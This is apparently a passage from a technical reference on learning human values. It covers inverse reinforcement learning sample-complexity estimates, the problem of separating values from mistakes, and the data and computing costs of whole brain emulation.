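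Critics dispute some of the larger claims about Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in the training data may explain part of Centaur's success. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticizes treating prediction as explanation, but credits the project with putting data from many different experiments into one format.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) enlarged the dataset to 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. They found that telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available, made almost no difference to its predictions. Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, made predictions slightly worse in almost every comparison. In one family of models, this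 loss grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations over several generations. Centaur's extra training instead improved predictions on new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

An AI that asks a language model how people would react, as Dearnaley proposes, might therefore do better with a raw model than with an assistant. The same effect could help explain why Park's simulated players were too rational, since developers train assistants to give correct answers. Neither study tested this.

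Park and colleagues suggest combining what people say about themselves with records of what they do, such as their everyday computer use. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) gives an example of what a model can predict from such records. A person was switching between a cricket match and charts from a machine-learning project. The model correctly predicted that they would watch the match in full screen, leave full screen and look at the charts. It also predicted that they would finish by scrolling through YouTube comments, but they went back to the charts. Even correct predictions of every action might not have shown whether the person cared about the cricket or was only waiting for the charts to change.

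## Inferring values from choices

Researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning to answer questions like whether that person cared about the cricket. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores every situation, and a machine learns behaviour that scores well. The inverse version starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

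The estimate of 20 billion comes from a 2004 formula for how many demonstrations are enough to learn from. A later formula and a looser tolerance for error reduce the figure to about 19,000. But no number of demonstrations can separate people's values from their mistakes without assumptions about which is which.

### From choices to weights

Suppose a woman can walk home along a busy road in 10 minutes or through a park in 15. She chooses the park, so if she is choosing well, the park is worth more than five minutes of her time. Another day a gate is locked and the park route takes 25 minutes. She chooses the road, so the park is worth less than 15 minutes. If the park route took 20 minutes, her choice would halve the remaining range, which is one bit of information if both choices are equally likely.

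Her choices show only how the two values compare. Doubling both values would not change her choices, which would also fit somebody who cared about neither and so found every route equally good. This ambiguity is well known, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention several rules for picking one reward function from the many that fit. One picks the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

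Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do well without finding the true reward. They describe each situation s by k features, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + … + w_k φ_k(s).

The absolute values of the weights add up to at most one. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as a reward now. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrator looks roughly 10 steps ahead, and with γ = 0.99, roughly 100.

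The total reward for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, then depends only on how much of each feature it produces over time. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals will earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. It starts with an arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy the learner has tried by the widest margin, and works out the best policy for those weights to try next. When the margin falls below a chosen limit, the learner stops and mixes the policies it has tried to match the demonstrator's totals.

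Abbeel and Ng proved that the following number of demonstrations, m, is enough:

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is how far the learner's total reward may fall below the demonstrator's, and δ is the probability that the method fails.

### Twenty billion or nineteen thousand

*value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* applies this formula to human values, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For simple values, with 10 features and γ = 0.9, the first factor is 20/0.01², or 200,000, and the logarithm is about 6, which gives 1.2 million demonstrations. For complex values, with 1,000 features and γ = 0.99, the answer is 21 billion, and the essay concludes that "we are doomed" if learning human values takes that many. It offers the hope that evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. People's inconsistency would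 then be a side effect of compression, and their values would be simple enough to learn.

The formula is most sensitive to precision and to how far ahead people look. Halving ε multiplies the number of demonstrations by four, and looking ten times further ahead multiplies it by 100. A hundred times as many features multiplies it by 177, so the number grows only a little faster than k. Reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.05% raises the number of demonstrations only from 1.2 million to 2.1 million.

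However, the essay describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, when it is much stricter. ε is measured in units of total reward, which can reach 1/(1 − γ), or 10 and 100 in these examples, so an error of 0.1 is 1% or 0.1% of the largest possible total. With a true 10% tolerance, the effect of looking further ahead cancels out, and the same formula gives 12,000 demonstrations for simple values and 2.1 million for complex ones.

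The number of features also matters less than the 2004 formula suggests. Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a similar guarantee with

m ≥ [2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is a third of ε if the other sources of error are negligible. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. Abbeel and Ng's proof measures every feature so precisely that the learner does well even if all the errors combine. But the weights add up to at most one, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. Syed and Schapire believe that their smaller number is enough for the 2004 method too.

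The first column of results below uses the essay's settings, and the other two are further calculations from the 2007 formula.

| Features and discount | 2004 formula, ε = 0.1 | 2007 formula, ε = 0.1 | 2007 formula, 10% of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| k = 10, γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 108 million | 11,000 |
| k = 1,000, γ = 0.9 | 212 million | 1.9 million | 19,000 |
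| k = 1,000, γ = 0.99 | 21 billion | 191 million | 19,000 |

In the last two columns, learning complex values takes less than twice as many demonstrations as learning simple ones. The essay's argument that complex values would be unlearnable therefore depends on a loose step in an old proof.

If each step lasts a minute, a demonstration long enough for the 21 billion estimate takes about eleven and a half hours. The proposed film of a thousand volunteers would contain about 2.2 million such demonstrations, which is roughly a ten-thousandth of 21 billion but more than a hundred times 19,000. This comparison overstates the film's usefulness, because the theorems assume independent demonstrations by a single demonstrator, and the volunteers would have different values.

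Even the smaller numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. A few regions carried rewards, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. With the essay's settings, the 2004 formula gives about a billion demonstrations for this problem, but the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator with 15 features, two minutes of driving were enough for the learner to imitate each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

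### What the learner has learned

The guarantee concerns performance, so the learner can succeed without finding the right reward. One driver in the simulator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any in the way. The learner copied this style, but its reward weights gave collisions a small positive value. An AI that used those weights in another setting, such as a car park, might try to cause collisions.

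Syed and Schapire point out that a learner that matches a demonstrator also matches the demonstrator's faults, so it does almost as badly as a bad demonstrator. *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes this kind of imitation from learning what people care about well enough to achieve it better than they could themselves. Most hopes for a very capable AI depend on learning values that well.

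Syed and Schapire's method can outperform the demonstrator if someone first specifies which features are good and which are bad. It then finds the policy that does best under the least favourable feature weights. This works even without demonstrations, although the resulting policy is cautious. Labelling 1,000 features as good or bad takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, so a very short message can replace some of the demonstration data.

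The message is short because the learner already has the features. A program can easily detect a collision in a simulator, but nobody has written one that measures dignity or friendship in a video. Abbeel and Ng assume this perception problem is already solved. If the true reward depends partly on something no feature measures, more demonstrations won't make up for it. In Syed and Schapire's analysis, with γ = 0.99, a missing part worth 0.01 per step can add 2 to the error, out of a possible total of 100.

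The weighted sum also assumes away much of the fragility problem. If a thousand needs matter equally, each has a weight of 0.001, and a learner that ignores one loses at most 0.1% of the largest possible total, so Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would get an excellent score. If neglecting one need can ruin everything else, the reward isn't a simple sum of the needs, and these estimates don't apply unless the model includes features for combinations of needs.

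### How many are necessary

Other researchers have proved lower bounds, which are numbers of observations that no method can do without in the worst case. Metelli and colleagues considered a learner that wants to find every reward function compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour. It can pick any situation and ask both what would happen after an action and what the demonstrator would do. The number of queries it needs grows at least as fast as

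(H³SA/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S),

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of time steps. Leaving out an unknown constant, 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 100 steps give about 10^15 queries at ε = 0.1.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the easier goal of finding one reward function that produces the demonstrator's behaviour. Their lower bound grows as n log n for n situations, or about 7,000 samples for 1,000 situations, again ignoring constant factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) considers learners that can also watch less skilled demonstrators, but its worst-case bound still grows with the square of the number of situations.

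These bounds aren't directly comparable with the 19,000 demonstrations, because they include the data needed to learn how actions change the world, which an AI could learn from other sources, and they treat every situation as separate. Hibbard's world of 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 situations, so Komanduru and Honorio's bound would be around 10^32 and that of Metelli and colleagues above 10^60. A learner therefore can't feasibly learn human values one situation at a time. It has to generalise, which requires features or some other knowledge of how situations resemble one another.

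### Asking people to compare

An AI could also ask people which of two outcomes they prefer. Each answer carries at most one bit, so finding 10 weights to a precision of 5 bits each takes at least 50 comparisons, and finding 1,000 takes at least 5,000. Careless answers and badly chosen questions would raise these numbers, but they are still far below the numbers of demonstrations in the table, partly because the questioner can ask about what is still uncertain.

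*value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* proposes a test in which people make many comparisons about their values and researchers measure how well the first N answers predict the rest. If values have about 10 dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. Park and colleagues' interviews levelled off in a similar way, with a fifth of the transcript giving most of the benefit. Preferences in trained language models also seem to vary along few dimensions.

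The test would be worth doing, but its result would depend on the questions. A hundred questions about tax and immigration might reveal only two or three dimensions, because people's answers to them are correlated. Questions about friendship, boredom and death could reveal others. The test would also miss anything on which everybody agrees, such as a dislike of being burned, because those answers can be predicted without any comparisons. As in the elephant example, ten numbers can summarise somebody's values only for a reader who already knows what the ten dimensions mean.

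### The right kind of data

*Data for IRL*, a summary of a research project on learning values from behaviour, lists several ways a large dataset can still be unsuitable, including a lack of variety. A debate about nuclear disarmament reveals how people value safety, but a debate about Covid-19 measures also involves freedom, so somebody who had seen only the first couldn't predict the second. Social media posts are easy to collect but cover few of the situations in which people express their values. If each of a thousand contexts needed its own 19,000 demonstrations, the total would be 19 million.

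The data also goes out of date because values change. Few people today would want an AI to act on the values of 1522. Hibbard's agent periodically relearns everyone's values for this reason. A single large collection of data, such as five years of film, wouldn't be enough.

Some recordings leave out information the learner needs to interpret them. One example in *Data for IRL* shows only part of a journey, and the reward could be in any of six places. In another, an agent fetches a key from one corner and uses it to open a chest in a different corner. The record doesn't show who has the key, so a standard method infers that something along the way is rewarding. A different method does much better on the same example, so the choice of algorithm can partly make up for poor data.

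False beliefs are harder to deal with. A person who takes the long way home may not know about a shortcut, and a learner that assumes they do will wrongly infer that they prefer the longer route. The learner's own false beliefs can cause the same problem. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, a demonstrator picks an action that leads to a good outcome slightly more than half the time. If the learner estimates that chance at slightly less than half, this small error makes it infer that the demonstrator prefers the bad outcome.

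Shared values reduce the data needed for each person, just as shared knowledge reduces the storage. But the AI also needs to learn from a wide range of people, because a programmer in Silicon Valley and a farmer in India would teach it different things. The project's author calls these conclusions about human values armchair reasoning. A commenter thought variety of context was a minor problem compared with people's poor planning and limited knowledge, and expected comparisons to work better than demonstrations.

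### Inferring values from other values

People have never had the chance to show most of their preferences. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he is sure a cousin of Emmanuel Macron wouldn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never met this cousin or seen them run away from one. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as health.

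He argues that an AI could do the same, because people value many things only as a means to something else. His formula gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x_i),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each impact term is the difference that o makes, in the person's view, to the expected value of another outcome x_i. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to somebody, and that a vaccine would reduce their risk from 10% to 4%. The expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6. To someone already immune it is worth nothing. The inference also works backwards, because seeing somebody get vaccinated is evidence that they don't want flu.

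This could greatly reduce the data required. A learner that understands infections doesn't need separate observations about vaccines, masks and washing hands. In terms of description length, it has to store what people value for its own sake and can work out much of the rest from its knowledge of the world. De Font-Reaulx also expects this approach to work for catastrophes that have never happened, since these would damage many things people already care about. He doesn't estimate how many observations the approach would save.

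His examples don't fully support his conclusion that human values are not irreducibly complex. They show that people can derive many values from more basic ones, but Frankena's list consists of things that people value for their own sake. Those basic values are also hardest to identify when the things people might value have always occurred together. Almost everybody who has had the feeling of friendship has had it with a real friend, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour whether they want only the feeling, like Yudkowsky's imaginary mind.

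### Values and mistakes

All these methods need some assumption about how well people pursue what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows why that assumption can't come from the behaviour itself. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The paper gives the learner the best possible chance by assuming it already knows π perfectly.

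A man who runs for a train and misses it may have wanted to catch it and misjudged the time, or he may have wanted to run and miss it, and succeeded. Any reward function will fit his behaviour if the learner combines it with a suitable planner. An AI that picks one of these reward functions and maximises it can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and describe three very simple explanations that are useless for this purpose:

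- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

A learner can build each of these from π with a few extra instructions. No explanation can be much shorter than π, because running the planner on the reward produces π. All three are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length. A fourth explanation, about as long as the correct one, reverses both the correct planner and the correct reward, so that the person has the opposite of their real values but acts against those opposite values.

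More observations can't help distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves an explanation's initial probability, and that the correct explanation is 100 bits longer than a useless one. The correct explanation then starts out 2^100 times less likely, and no observation changes that ratio.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, with some evidence but no proof, that the correct explanation is longer. A description of somebody's biases would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in different ways, and participants in one experiment sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational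 after hearing an argument. A correct explanation must therefore settle many questions that the behaviour leaves open.

This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. If people could reasonably settle 100 yes-or-no questions either way, there would be 2^100 acceptable explanations. Together, these could be about as probable as one useless explanation that is 100 bits shorter than each of them. The learner still couldn't tell whether the explanation it picked was acceptable or useless, but it would have a fair chance of picking an acceptable one.

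A more direct challenge to the conjecture is that the shortest description of human behaviour might consist of people's real goals and real methods of planning. The useless explanations would then have to include that description plus a few extra instructions. If those instructions took 20 bits, the correct explanation would be about a million times more likely than any useless one. This challenge works only if brains contain something close to a separate reward and planner, which is doubtful. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that people attribute preferences to each other to work out what would satisfy them. The best description for that purpose may not be the best one for predicting behaviour.

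Even a successful challenge wouldn't rule out the reversed explanation. A program that looks for the best option is no longer than one that looks for the worst. The learner would need at least one more bit to specify that people generally choose things because they like them.

Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding such assumptions deliberately. They call them normative because they concern what should count as a preference or a mistake. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn purely from observation. De Font-Reaulx relies on one such assumption, that people value things they believe will help them get what they want. The total length of the assumptions people would need is unknown. It belongs to the same term as the program that would read off the values of Dearnaley's simulated society, and Mindermann and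 Armstrong's result suggests that observing more behaviour isn't enough to obtain that program.

A discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* gives an example of an assumption that might be enough. The AI would first learn how people want their lives to go while they are still working out their values, such as having a safe place to think and talk. It would then learn their values only from lives like that. One participant replied that this treats people as reliable when they describe how they want to live, even if everything else they do could be mistaken. The proposer admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about that too. The other participant thought the result might still be close enough to give people a very good future.

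Another possibility is to look inside the brain. Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't, unless there was also a way to turn a snapshot of the brain into a list of the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Brain data could still rule out many explanations of a person's behavior. If activity associated with pain rose as the train pulled away, that would count against the idea that the man had wanted to miss it, but only if we had already assumed that such activity is a sign of disappointment.

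## Scanning and running a human brain

Whole brain emulation would be a far more ambitious use of brain data than ruling out explanations of somebody's behaviour. Researchers would scan a person's brain, trace its wiring, work out how each part behaves and run the result on a computer. Some people hope this would get human values into a machine without anyone having to list them or find features that capture them, because the copy would contain whatever produces those values.

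Scanning one human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images, although the finished model would need only a few petabytes. Running a fairly detailed model for a year would take between 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the higher figure is close to the largest AI training runs of 2025. The largest brain with a complete wiring diagram so far is a fruit fly's. Someone with a perfect copy of a human brain would still have to ask it what it values, or interpret its activity.

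### Copying a brain and imitating a person

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the roadmap's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail.

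A language model trained on somebody's diary is an example of a simulation. It can copy the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

Unlike Park and colleagues' simulated people, an accurate emulation would share money as the original person does, because the same circuits would make the decision. For the same reason, it would copy the person's moods, bad habits and mistakes.

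### Two zettabytes of pictures

The scan destroys the brain. After the person's death, technicians preserve the tissue's structure with chemicals, cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. Software lines up the pictures and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The resulting map of which neurons connect to which is called a connectome.

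To show the smallest connections, each point in the images should cover about 10 nanometres in every direction. A cubic millimetre then contains 10^15 points. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at two bytes per point the images take up

1.2 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 2 = 2.4 × 10^21 bytes,

or 2.4 zettabytes. The sizes and achievements in the next table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

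| Animal | Neurons | Images at 10 nm | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*, whole body) | 300 | 4–12 TB | About ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 TB | Complete brains |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 exabyte | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 zettabytes | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

At $10 per terabyte, storing the images of one human brain would cost about $24 billion. Compression software has shrunk similar images by a factor of up to 128. The same compression would reduce the images of a human brain to 19 exabytes and the storage cost to about $190 million.

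The useful information in a brain scan is about a million times smaller than the images. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay sceptical of emulation, allows 100 bits for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, or about 2 petabytes in total. About 36 of those bits identify which of the brain's 86 billion neurons is at the other end of the synapse. The rest record properties such as the synapse's strength, type and position. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 50 terabytes is much lower mainly because it counts only the strengths.

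The essay estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. The essay estimates that this could reduce the time to 16,000 machine-years and the cost to about $4 billion. This assumes that engineers can make the fastest of these microscopes work at a fine enough resolution, which they haven't yet done.

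Max Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, is less optimistic about the price. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he extrapolates from the expected cost of a mouse connectome and estimates that the first human one would cost about $100 billion.

Correcting the software's errors used to look even more expensive than taking the pictures. In the cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million years of full-time work. A tool that Google released in 2025 reduces the human work about 80-fold, which would still leave nearly two million years. Schons reports that many experts expect software to take over almost all of this work soon. Mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require that, because the budget allows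 only about one cent per neuron.

### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome doesn't show how the neurons behave. Electron microscope images show little about the chemicals a neuron releases or the receptors that detect them, and these affect how strongly one cell influences another. Expansion microscopy can show some of these molecules because technicians can wash the swollen tissue with dyes that stick to particular proteins.

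Researchers activated individual neurons in worms with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring diagram, partly because chemicals also travel between neurons outside the synapses.

Recording a living brain would supply much of the missing information, but nobody can record a whole one in enough detail. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half of the neurons, for a few minutes. In mice, researchers can record a million cells about 20 times a second, or about 20 million measurements per second. Schons thinks a full recording needs 200 measurements per neuron per second. At that rate, recording a human brain would require 17 trillion measurements per second, nearly a million times as many as in the mouse recordings.

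Researchers would therefore have to infer a human brain's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. They hope to learn the rules for doing this from small animals, where they can also measure behaviour. Schons calls this approach speculative, but promising and surprisingly neglected.

The rules for how the brain changes are harder to find than those for how it carries signals. A model without the rules for change could respond for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find the rules, because nobody has worked out the full set for even one type of neuron.

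Small errors in these rules could be especially bad for learning values. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a single genetic variant can measurably affect a person's style of thinking. According to the essay, a copy with slightly wrong rules would probably resemble the original person after long-term drug use, with recognisable speech and memories but different emotions and ways of learning. It might come to care about different things but still seem normal to anyone who tested it.

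### The same abilities or the same person

The best-known estimates of the computing power of the brain concern its abilities. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any task as well as a brain does, given the right software. He used four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
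- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method and finds its estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. A simple calculation shows where such numbers come from. If each of 170 trillion synapses receives one signal a second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to process, the total is 1.7 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second.

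The limit method gives a much higher ceiling. At body temperature, a brain that uses 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erased at least one bit, the brain could do the equivalent of at most that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. He gives the functional method less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain. He didn't check the communication estimates closely.

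Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He notes that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates also assume the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

A machine that met Carlsmith's standard could do accounting, prove theorems and write novels as well as people can, but it could have any goals. A copy of a person also has to preserve what distinguishes that person from equally capable people, such as devotion to a sister or a fear of dogs. Carlsmith's estimates therefore don't measure how much computing power a copy would need.

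Schons expects even the first human emulations to fall short of this. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains, so he thinks the first models won't have any particular person's memories or personality. That would seriously limit their use for learning human values. If Mollica and Piantadosi are right that word meanings account for most of what people learn about language, and if each brain stores those meanings in different places, combining several brains might lose all of them. The resulting emulation could be closer to a newborn than to an adult, and would need to be raised.

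### The cost of running it

The detailed model in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which takes its inputs from the data behind the 2025 report, divides each neuron into five compartments. In its basic version, the computer updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, at about eight operations each:

1.7 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

The neurons themselves add only about 2%. For the mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give around 0.1 petaFLOP per second (10^14 FLOP per second), while Schons gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP per second. They probably disagree because the smaller number is close to what the neurons would need without their synapses.

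Most of those updates accomplish nothing, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. A more efficient program would update a synapse only when a signal arrives, using about 100 operations each time. At one signal per second, all the synapses would need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which is within Carlsmith's range. The neurons would then account for most of the computation. After allowing for learning and inefficiencies, the essay estimates the total at 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second.

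Nobody knows whether this level of detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open the possibility that a faithful emulation would have to include individual molecules. The last row of the table uses 10^22 FLOP per second to illustrate a finer model. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds.

| Target | FLOP per second | One simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's abilities, low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 3 × 10^20 FLOP |
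| A brain's abilities, amount that is probably enough | 10^15 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| A brain's abilities, high end of the range | 10^17 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Detailed emulation, efficient program | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Detailed emulation, basic program | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Finer emulation | 10^22 | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |

If simulating a brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, simulating one for a year would take less computation than training the imaginary 8-billion-parameter model from the start of this reference. Three rented chips could do it for about $50,000 if the right software existed. If it takes 10^22 FLOP per second, a simulated year would take about 600 times as much computation as the largest training runs of 2025.

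Brain emulation also uses AI chips inefficiently. Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI, is fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers, but a brain model consists mostly of small, scattered updates. The chip runs these at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so the finer emulation would need 150 million H100s. According to one forecast quoted in the essay, the world's total AI computing power will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026.

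For the efficient version of the detailed emulation, memory is a bigger problem than speed. The state of all the synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing it would take more than 40,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the emulation would cost more than $80,000 an hour to run. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would reduce the number to about 12,000, though each chip costs more.

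The essay's central estimate is 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. This estimate depends on the assumption that the model can leave out many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested whether that works in a detailed brain model, let alone whether the person's values would survive it. The author acknowledges that Claude, a language model, wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed costs. The main totals follow from the stated assumptions, but those assumptions are rough.

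### What researchers have built

The largest brain simulation so far had 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran it in 2024 on about 14,000 chips. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, so the run would have taken about ten hours. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual connections. They also gave each neuron only 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation showed that computers can run a model of this size, but it did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

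The most convincing results come from fruit flies. In 2024, a team that included Philip Shiu, who also worked on the 2025 report, published a model based on the complete wiring of a fly's brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Most of its settings came from the wiring and earlier measurements. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, until signals from the fly's sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding muscle about as strongly as they should.

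The team then tested 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, such as which neurons a fly needs to extend its mouthparts. About 91% were correct. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring alone determines much of behaviour. But the virtual neurons didn't fire unless stimulated, most of the simulated brain was inactive during the tests, and the model couldn't learn. The behaviours tested were also simple reflexes that neuroscientists already understood well. Nobody has shown that a similar model could reproduce a fly's choice between two things it wants.

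Nobody has fully emulated the worm, even though it has only 300 neurons and scientists published its wiring in 1986. One of the best models, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, but the model's connections never change. Schons attributes the lack of a full emulation to a lack of data, because the worm's twisting body makes its neurons very hard to track. This is plausible, but lack of data will be a much greater problem in humans.

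A project on young zebrafish is collecting data on both wiring and neural activity from the same animal. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons while a fish performed various tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. In early 2026 Schons expected the fish's connectome to be ready later in the year. He thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years.

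If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for around $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away.

### Training on brain recordings

A less demanding approach is to train an ordinary neural network to predict brain activity, without copying the brain's structure. In one project, researchers combined recordings from 284 worms and trained networks on the first half of each recording. The networks predicted activity in the second half fairly accurately for up to about 20 seconds. Recordings like these also take up much less storage than scans. In a separate study, about 1,000 minutes of recordings from some 60 worms took up 30 gigabytes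 after processing, less than a hundredth of the size of the images needed to map one worm.

Another project trained a network mainly on behaviour. Researchers filmed 459 pairs of courting fruit flies and recorded how the males moved and sang. They switched off 23 types of visual neuron, each in a different group of males. When they trained the network on males with one type switched off, they switched off the matching part of the network too. They never trained it on brain activity, but its internal signals had a correlation of 0.35 with those of real neurons.

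This result is encouraging for learning about a mind from the outside, but it relied on disabling parts of the flies' brains, which researchers can't do to people just to find out what they care about. Scanners that work through the skull also average over thousands to millions of neurons, so many different brain processes could produce the same recording.

A network trained on such scans would still be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, but it could add information missing from the lifelogging project's film. For example, two volunteers might look equally polite at the same dinner, and a scan might show that only one was enjoying it.

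### Whether a copy would be worth it

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulation is a poor investment for people who want to make advanced AI safe. Its first objection is that AI able to match people at most work is likely to arrive well before Schons's date for a human emulation. The author expects such AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It could speed up emulation research, but neurons in a dish would still take one to three months to mature, and a cautious team would test a mouse first. The author therefore thinks a human emulation would take at least six more months, and could easily take more than a year.

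Emulated people would also be expensive workers. The author estimates that they could run at up to five times normal speed, so an hour of their work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A copy might be no more trustworthy than an AI, especially if errors in the model left the person effectively drunk or insane. Making the copy more intelligent would be riskier, since even small chemical changes to a brain can alter someone's personality.

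An emulation might reveal little about human values that researchers couldn't learn more cheaply in other ways. Language models have already learned a great deal about values from human writing, and researchers can interview people instead of killing them to scan their brains. Brain research may also explain how rewards and motives work long before anyone completes an emulation. One copied person wouldn't represent everybody, so a project to study human values in general would have to scan many brains.

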